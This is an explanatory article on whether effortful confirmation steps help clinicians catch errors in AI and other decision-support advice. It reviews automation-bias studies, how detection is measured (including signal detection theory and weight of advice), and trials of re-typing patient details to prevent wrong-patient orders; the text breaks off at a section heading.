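# Effortful confirmation steps in clinical decision support and the detection of AI errors

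## Why clinicians are asked to confirm AI advice, and what they miss

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice might be an alert about two drugs that interact, a risk score for sepsis, a mark on a mammogram or a suggested diagnosis. Some systems follow fixed rules, while others use machine learning. More recently, some clinicians have started to consult large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

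AI advice usually has no effect until someone acts on it, as when a doctor sees a sepsis score and decides whether to order antibiotics. A confirmation step is any action the clinician must complete before the advice or the order takes effect. Often it is one click, but some hospitals and software makers require more, such as a second login, retyping the patient's name, a forced wait or a written reason. They hope the extra effort will make clinicians notice when the software is wrong. All such steps add friction, meaning anything in an interface that slows the user down, whether or not it protects anyone.

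### The clinician as the last check

An automated system is usually called "human in the loop" when a person reviews its output before it has consequences. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), this makes the clinician "the final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises what the AI produced instead of working out a diagnosis or drafting a message from scratch.

It makes sense to have a clinician confirm AI advice, partly because a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and notice things that never reached the record. Another reason is accountability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, contrasts an unaided decision, for which one licensed clinician is accountable, with algorithmic advice, where accountability is spread across developers, hospitals and users. Requiring a clinician's signature makes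 one person accountable again. That clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following bad advice, or for ignoring good advice.

Regulators also rely on the clinician's review. In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for this exclusion, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software's purpose must include letting clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Products for time-critical decisions are still regulated as devices. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* adds that the FDA considers over-reliance a particular risk when time is short. The condition on the software's purpose does not address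 how often clinicians actually review the basis for its recommendations.

The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Makers must help users become aware that people tend to over-rely on AI. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that this focus on makers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. For most AI medical devices, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028, after an amendment this July postponed them.

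All of this assumes that the clinician actually checks the AI's advice. AHRQ doubts that people review AI output consistently, and Sánchez points out that a clinician can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

A doctor cannot tell from one patient's alert how often a model misses cases or raises false alarms, however carefully they read it. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial risk score, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Wong and colleagues then checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations. They found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

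### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the software suggests the wrong category for a mammogram and the radiologist records it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and a radiologist who would have found it without the software passes the image as normal.

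AHRQ links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It also describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is rarely wrong. Hospitals buy AI partly to save effort, which clinicians can easily do by checking its advice less.

The clearest early measurement of commission errors came from mammography. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

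When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. On the twelve images with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, reports that only five readers were very experienced, compared with eleven in each of the other groups. In the same release, Dratsch suggested safeguards such as showing the system's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but he did not mention extra confirmation steps.

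These figures are better evidence that wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists than of how often they do so in practice. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems that hospitals use, as Sánchez notes, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The readers also didn't rate the same images without AI, so some of the twelve may have been hard to read regardless of the suggestion.

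Studying omission errors required a different experiment, which Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation bias in action*. They used a real product and ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, assessed them again with AI prompts on the images, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark and 14 cancer-free cases that it marked wrongly.

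On the unmarked cancers, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers' eyes also rested on fewer points per second in those cases (0.44, down from 0.47), but that drop of about 6% seems small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked cases with AI and only 21% without it. This is surprising because the work of Dratsch and colleagues suggests that readers would follow the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three false marks. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it unaided, and only two did so with the AI's marks in view.

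One explanation is that readers can quickly check a mark on an image by looking at the spot and deciding for themselves, whereas a suggested category is already a conclusion. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis for why AI helps more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis. The study also has weaknesses. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limitations that the researchers acknowledged, including the use of a single vendor's software and the readers' limited experience of using AI.

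Still, the result on unmarked cancers is a problem for anyone designing confirmation steps, because most such steps depend on something the software has displayed. When the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has no alert to acknowledge or recommendation to justify. Hall quotes different advice from Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the study: each institution should regularly test its AI on cases representative of its own population.

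### Trained physicians and wrong advice from GPT-4o

A hospital could skip the extra steps and instead teach clinicians that the software makes mistakes, trusting them to check. In a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied physicians who had received this kind of training.

The 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases, or vignettes, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with seeded errors in three of the six cases, meaning the researchers had planted wrong advice to see whether the physicians would catch it. Consulting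 the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) planned to award points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

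*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's 2025 preprint, reports a mean score of 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given advice with seeded errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was larger for the accuracy of the top diagnosis, which was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

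The average probably understates how much a bad recommendation lowers scores, because half of the cases in the error group came with sound advice and some physicians never looked at the AI's answer. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the whole raw gap of 11.6 points came from the other three, where the loss was about 23 points. This is a rough estimate, but the spread of scores is consistent with it. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the error group and 19.7 in the other, as one would expect if the error group did well on some cases and badly on others.

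Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have prevented some errors even though others remained. It also had no group working without AI. The cases were fictitious and half of the advice contained errors, so the drop may differ in size on a ward. The trial does provide a baseline for confirmation steps. The physicians knew that the model could be wrong and were free to ignore it, but the registration describes no step that made them stop and check, and they still missed planted errors. A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt intended to reduce this problem in 72 AI-trained physicians.

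Clinicians can also make mistakes by trusting AI too little. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation the researchers offered but did not test was that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A confirmation step that only makes clinicians more suspicious could make this worse, because they would catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations, which is called false rejection.

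### What the steps demand

The most useful way to sort confirmation steps is by what they make the clinician do.

| Kind of step | What the clinician has to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Log in again or enter a password | Who is acting |
| Acknowledging | Click "OK" or "accept" | That somebody clicked |
| Re-typing | Enter the patient's name, number or dose again | A wrong patient or a wrong value |
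| Waiting | Sit out a delay before the button works | Nothing directly, but it leaves time for a second look |
| Giving a reason | Write or select grounds for accepting or overriding | Whether the clinician can state any grounds |
| Deciding first | Record a judgement before the advice appears | Whether clinician and software disagree |

An acknowledgement takes a single click. The other five steps are effortful, meaning they take more than a click, but effort alone doesn't make a step relevant to the error at hand. A physician in the GPT-4o trial who was about to accept a planted wrong diagnosis could have logged in again and typed the patient's name perfectly, and the diagnosis would still have been wrong. Re-typing the name makes more sense as a check against entering the right order in the wrong patient's chart.

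Giving a reason and deciding first at least involve the medical content. Deciding first is also the only step in the table that makes the clinician search for a problem before knowing whether the software has marked one, so it might help catch omission errors. The order may matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

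Each of these steps takes time, and saving time is a large part of what AI offers. Sánchez reports that in the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomised more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. A slow confirmation step on every image would reduce that saving. When software is often wrong, clinicians would spend more time on confirmation for each correct alert. Only 12% of the Epic sepsis alerts were correct, so a step on each alert would interrupt a clinician about eight times for every true alert.

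The main questions about each kind of confirmation step are whether it raises the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject or correct), how much time it takes, and how much good advice it leads clinicians to reject. Few trials have tested these steps directly against AI errors, and those are small. Much of the other evidence comes from alerts and from systems for ordering drugs and tests, where the mistake is often the clinician's and the software's advice may be sound.

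## How studies measure whether clinicians catch AI errors

To count the errors that clinicians catch, researchers must know which recommendations were wrong. In everyday care nobody knows this at the time, and for some patients nobody ever finds out. In most studies, researchers therefore plant errors in invented cases or in past cases with a known outcome, and record what clinicians do.

### The seeded-error experiment

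This method is older than today's AI. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) used it in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* to test medication alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when an order looks unsafe. Such alerts traditionally use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the study design still works for AI advice.

The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each prescribed for nine invented patients, using a short history and a list of medicines to order. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient and the rest were safe. Doctors and pharmacists helped write the cases so that the error would be unmistakable, because researchers can't score a catch if experts disagree about the right answer. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

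The researchers then varied what the software did. For three of each student's cases it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three it correctly warned them when they ordered the dangerous medicine. For the last three it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one, creating one chance for an omission error and one for a commission error. The researchers randomised which advice went with which case, and in what order, so harder cases or better students could not explain a difference between the conditions.

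Students could respond to an alert by removing the medicine or by overriding the alert and giving a reason. They could also open a built-in drug reference at any time. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students to double-check them.

| What the software did | Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
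| Gave no alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Gave a correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed the danger and gave a false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The condition without alerts is essential for measuring how many errors the misleading software added. Students missed about half of the dangerous medicines when they had no software to rely on, and the misleading software raised that by 28.7 percentage points, to the 77.8% in the bottom row. Lyell and colleagues write this as "28.7% more" errors, which is easy to misread as a relative increase. The relative increase is about 58%. Neither the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues nor the GPT-4o trial included a no-alert condition.

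Correct alerts cut missed errors from 49% to 8%. A confirmation step that made students distrust every alert could undo some of that gain.

Researchers can test a confirmation step by running the same conditions with and without it, but this takes many participants. Lyell and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points, whereas the GPT-4o trial had 44 physicians. A confirmation step might well have an effect smaller than 25 points, which would take even more participants to detect.

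Scoring was simple in this experiment because a student either prescribed the medicine or didn't. Free-text diagnoses need a human marker, who may mark more harshly or leniently after learning that a physician saw wrong advice. Blinded marking, as in the GPT-4o trial, prevents this bias.

The pattern in the table also appears with AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI. The percentages from the alert experiment may not carry over to physicians using AI. Its participants were students with little prescribing experience, no patient was at risk, and they could check a false alert by reading one page of a drug reference. Physicians who doubt a language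 model's diagnosis often have no comparable page to check.

Written cases also limit what a study can show. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents judged text descriptions of mammogram and ultrasound findings, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have spotted the AI's mistake on the image itself.

### Why the detection rate is not enough

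A higher catch rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians have become better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. If a hospital adds a confirmation step and its clinicians catch six out of ten wrong recommendations instead of four, they may just be rejecting more recommendations overall. A clinician who rejected every recommendation without reading it would catch all ten.

Signal detection theory deals with this problem by separately measuring how well people can tell wrong advice from right advice and how willing they are to reject advice at all. In this model, every recommendation leaves the clinician with some doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong advice looks convincing and some good advice looks odd. The clinician rejects any recommendation that raises more doubt than a certain threshold.

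Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it in standard deviations, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A d′ of zero means the clinician cannot tell the two groups apart. Response bias, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is zero at the midpoint, positive when the clinician is reluctant to reject advice, and negative when the clinician is quick to reject it.

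Researchers calculate both from two proportions. H is the detection rate, and F is the share of correct recommendations that the clinician rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, lower proportions give negative numbers, and higher ones give positive numbers.

In this invented case, a clinician reviews 100 recommendations, 10 wrong and 90 correct. The last column shows a hypothetical better step.

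| | No step | With the step | With a better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 90) | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Without the confirmation step, the hit rate H is 4/10 and the false-alarm rate F is 5/90. Their z values are −0.25 and −1.59, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.59 = 1.34 and c is (0.25 + 1.59)/2 = 0.92. With the step, H is 6/10 and F is 14/90. Their z values are 0.25 and −1.01, so d′ is about 1.27 and c is about 0.38.

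The detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, but sensitivity (d′) does not. The clinician has become more suspicious and rejects more of all advice, good and bad. The two extra catches come with nine extra rejections of good advice, so wrong decisions rise from 11 to 18. The better step in the last column also brings two extra catches but no extra false rejections, so d′ rises.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in signal detection theory. In this case, clinicians wrongly reject 4.5 more correct recommendations for each extra error they catch. That may be worthwhile if the missed error is a fatal dose and a false rejection leads only to a phone call to the pharmacy. It is not if rejecting good advice delays antibiotics for a patient with sepsis.

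The same calculation roughly works for the alerts in the prescribing experiment, where students overrode 35.7% of the false alerts and 8.3% of the correct ones. Pooled over all students, this gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.9. The students could somewhat distinguish false alerts from correct ones, but they were very reluctant to override either kind.

If a physician sees three seeded errors and catches all three, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, and to do the same for false alarms. Three catches out of three then become 3.5/4, or 87.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Even with the correction, when there are only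 three seeded errors, one more catch raises a physician's d′ by at least 0.6, so individual scores mean very little and researchers have to combine results from many clinicians.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the threshold moves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants saw recommendations from GPT-4, which the researchers had selected so that 70% were right. Neither accuracy nor average sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working without AI did. Word puzzles are very different from clinical decisions, and c in this study describes judgements about the puzzle, not about whether the AI was wrong. The result is still a good reason for trials to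 report both sensitivity and c.

### Counting changed minds

Studies can also measure the influence of advice by recording a person's answer before the advice appears and comparing it with their final one. The switch rate is how often people change their first answer to the AI's answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that counting agreement alone is not enough, because a person who agrees with the AI may have deferred to it or may already have thought the same thing.

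In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

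The researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the participant's initial estimate was on the opposite side of the cut-off from the AI's, and the participant then switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these assessments and made a correct answer wrong in the other 38. The study's automation bias rate is those 38 out of 560, or about 7%.

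The 7% rate is 38 out of all 560 assessments, but the AI can only turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the AI is wrong and the person was initially right. As a share of those assessments alone, the rate must be higher. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may reflect people who would have changed their estimate anyway.

Such errors were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. But they were larger under time pressure, when the final estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points away from the truth, compared with 19.4 points without it. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 19 errors in each condition and their size varied a lot, and the researchers did not test it statistically. Still, it shows why a study should record how bad an error is as well as whether it occurred.

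For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its answer. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the AI's, and negative when someone moves away from the advice.

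Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the remaining gap to the AI's answer. However, it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the AI's answer or away from it. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% scores −0.5 on the original formula but 0.25 on the variant, which looks like mild trust. The average score on the variant was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

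A weight of 0.5 means the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's answer, which is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist, but it is harmful when the AI is wrong in that case. A lower average weight with a confirmation step would therefore have shown only that clinicians followed the AI less.

These measures also fit language models poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice, and that the answer may be partly right. A physician might reject the model's diagnosis but order the test it suggested. The researchers propose other measures, such as how closely the final text resembles the model's output and, in studies with planted errors, whether users check the model's claims.

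Measuring switching also complicates research on confirmation steps, because researchers have to ask for an answer before the advice appears, and deciding first is itself an effortful step. If every group in a trial has to do it, no group works the way most clinicians do. Rosbach and colleagues kept the two answers at least two weeks apart, which helps but would rarely be possible with real patients.

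### What an overall score hides

Some trials, including the GPT-4o trial, score a whole diagnostic write-up and report one total. The total is a reasonable measure of clinical reasoning but an imprecise measure of whether a physician caught an error, because a physician can accept a wrong top diagnosis and still earn points for listing the patient's symptoms correctly. In the GPT-4o trial, the gap between the groups was smaller for the total score than for the top diagnosis.

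A confirmation step could also raise the total score without helping physicians catch more errors. If the step makes physicians write down their reasons, they may earn more points for supporting findings even when they accept the same wrong diagnoses as before.

Plain accuracy has a related problem, because it mixes cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets were medical, covering skin lesions or colonoscopy. In the usual arrangement, the AI advised a person, who then decided. In the alternative, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed.

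The alternative was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the usual arrangement, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Its overall accuracy was higher because it did better in the 77% of cases where the AI was right. A hospital might reasonably prefer it on these figures, but one that looked only at overall accuracy wouldn't know that more AI errors were getting through.

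Berger and colleagues also looked at how people with an AI adviser handled disagreement. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong and they had started out right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Failing to take correct advice was therefore a bigger problem than following wrong advice, and a step designed to make people doubt the AI would have addressed the smaller problem. A trial can show this only if it reports results separately for right and wrong advice.

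### Time, eye movements and self-reports

If a confirmation step works, it presumably does so by making clinicians check more. Researchers can try to observe this checking directly, and the time clinicians spend is the easiest thing to record.

The software in the prescribing experiment logged when students opened the drug reference and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses these logs. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. Since the researchers assigned the alerts at random, the alerts probably caused the drop.

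Students who made errors also spent less of their time reading the reference. The share was 24.7% for those who made omission errors and 28.4% for those who avoided them. For commission errors after a false alert, the figures were 23.6% and 29.7%. This is weaker evidence because students chose how long to read, and those who read more may also have been more careful or knowledgeable. The differences are also small, at roughly six to ten seconds of the median 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short case.

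Without alerts, 35% of participants made an omission error even though they had opened the reference that would have revealed it. With wrong alerts, 46% did. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". Like tracking which references people open, eye-tracking shows what they looked at but not how they interpreted it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' eye movements barely changed with AI, but the readers missed far more of the cancers it left unmarked.

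Total time is an even weaker measure of the quality of checking, because a person can spend it reading, waiting or being confused. In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and people who only received a recommendation took 28.9, with no significant difference in accuracy. Researchers still need total time to measure the burden of a step, for instance as time spent per error caught.

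Asking clinicians whether they thought carefully takes few resources, but there is no established way to do it. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger found only one questionnaire close to what they needed, and nobody had validated it. Its items include "I checked the AI suggestions for errors". They drafted candidate items of their own but have not tested them. Brain recordings and pupil measurements don't rely on clinicians' answers, but they require equipment and expertise that few hospitals could spare for this purpose.

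Even a validated questionnaire would not measure whether students caught the AI's errors, because a student who opened the drug reference, read it and still prescribed the dangerous medicine could honestly answer that they had checked.

### When errors are rare

The biggest weakness of seeded-error studies is how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in three out of ten test cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the cases in both the GPT-4o trial's error group and the prescribing experiment with alerts switched on. Researchers include this many errors because, if only 1% of the advice were wrong, each participant would have to work through hundreds of cases to see a handful of errors. But the high error rate changes the result in two ways.

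The first is arithmetic. Suppose the hypothetical confirmation step from earlier still raises the detection rate from 40% to 60% and the false rejection rate from about 5.6% to 15.6%, and only the share of wrong advice changes.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong decisions per 100, no step | Wrong decisions per 100, with the step | Extra false rejections per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
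| 50% | 33 | 28 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 6 | 16 | about 50 |

A trial that seeded AI errors in half of its cases would find that the confirmation step reduces wrong decisions. If a hospital whose AI is wrong 1% of the time then adopted the step, it would have more than twice as many wrong decisions as before.

The rates probably don't stay the same, though, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. Earlier studies had found lower detection rates for wrist fractures and blood clots in the lungs when these were rare.

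Medical screening is at the rare end of this range. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity affects specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

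The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Evans and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shift in threshold, with radiologists needing more evidence to report cancer when it is rare. The values of d′ and c partly support this explanation. With cancer as the signal, c is about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so readers were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. This is a rough calculation from average rates, and the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they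 were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The researchers argue that this should have made them less careful there, which is reasonable but unproven.

None of these experiments used wrong AI advice as the rare target, so applying their results to confirmation steps is an inference, though a plausible one. Lyell and colleagues cite human factors research showing that people rely more heavily on automation when it is very accurate, which leaves them less able to notice when it fails. Detection rates are therefore likely to be higher in seeded-error studies than on a ward with a very accurate AI system.

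Making people slow down may not stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for these misses, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

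Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method of inserting known cases as a routine quality check. In principle, a hospital could adapt it to AI advice by adding fictitious patients with wrong recommendations to the ordinary queue and counting how many errors clinicians catch with and without a confirmation step. This would be slow, since inserting 50 cancers took nine months, and the hospital would have to ensure that no inserted case led to real treatment. Hospitals can also detect some errors from records they already keep. For example, a retract-and-reorder event, in which a clinician cancels an order within minutes and places it for another patient, can indicate a wrong-patient order, but this measure misses errors that nobody noticed.

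## Extra logins, confirmation clicks and re-entered patient details

The best comparison of low-effort and high-effort confirmation steps comes from research on a non-AI error, in which clinicians order a drug, scan or blood test in the wrong patient's chart. Hospitals process so many orders that researchers can test on thousands of clinicians whether a step prevents this error.

Most wrong-patient orders come from distraction. *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) reports that more than 80% of them in one study followed interruptions and frequent switching between patients. A doctor might open a second patient's chart to answer a nurse's question, forget to switch back, and order the first patient's antibiotic in the second patient's chart. Similar names played a part in only 3.2% of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders at New York-Presbyterian Hospital.

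### Finding wrong-patient orders in the records

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report wrong-patient orders, and the reports suggested about nine a year at an average hospital (Columbia University, *Our Impact*). Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, instead searched order records for retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten.

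The researchers phoned clinicians soon after this sequence happened to check how often it really was an error. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6 to 81.9) were wrong-patient orders. They then estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians had made the mistake.

About a quarter of the events are therefore false alarms. If a confirmation step has no effect on false alarms, the measure understates how much the step reduces genuine errors. A 40% fall in total events would then mean a fall of about 52% in genuine errors.

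A more serious weakness is that the measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues call these near misses because they never reach the patient (*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, 2026). Researchers assume that a step that prevents near misses also prevents the errors that nobody notices, which is plausible because both start with a clinician ordering in the wrong chart.

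But there is little evidence to test the assumption. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 studies and found very little about how clinicians notice their own mistakes. A confirmation step could make clinicians so sure they have the right patient that they look less carefully after signing. Retract-and-reorder events would then fall even if errors did not. Nobody has shown that this happens, but counting retract-and-reorder events can't rule it out.

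### One click compared with re-typing

Adelman and colleagues used the measure in a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011. They assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups:

- Clinicians in the first group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and clicked once to confirm the identity.
- Clinicians in the second group could not reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, sex and age.
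- Clinicians in the control group ordered as usual.

The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders that a clinician placed for one patient. Compared with the control group, the single click cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Re-typing cut them by about 40% (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). Columbia University gives the reduction from re-typing as 41%, presumably because of rounding. For events this rare, a change in the odds is practically the same as a change in the rate.

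The most useful result here is that clinicians who re-typed the details had about 29% lower odds of an event than those who clicked (0.60 / 0.84 = 0.71). The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Re-typing added 6.6 seconds to each session in a later project in the Bronx, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). A single click presumably takes much less time.

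This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because clinicians were treating real patients and were randomly assigned to one of the two steps. But the trial took place in one hospital system, lasted about seven months and used the ordering software of 2010. One step also took longer than the other, so typing was not the only difference between them.

### A forced delay in five emergency departments

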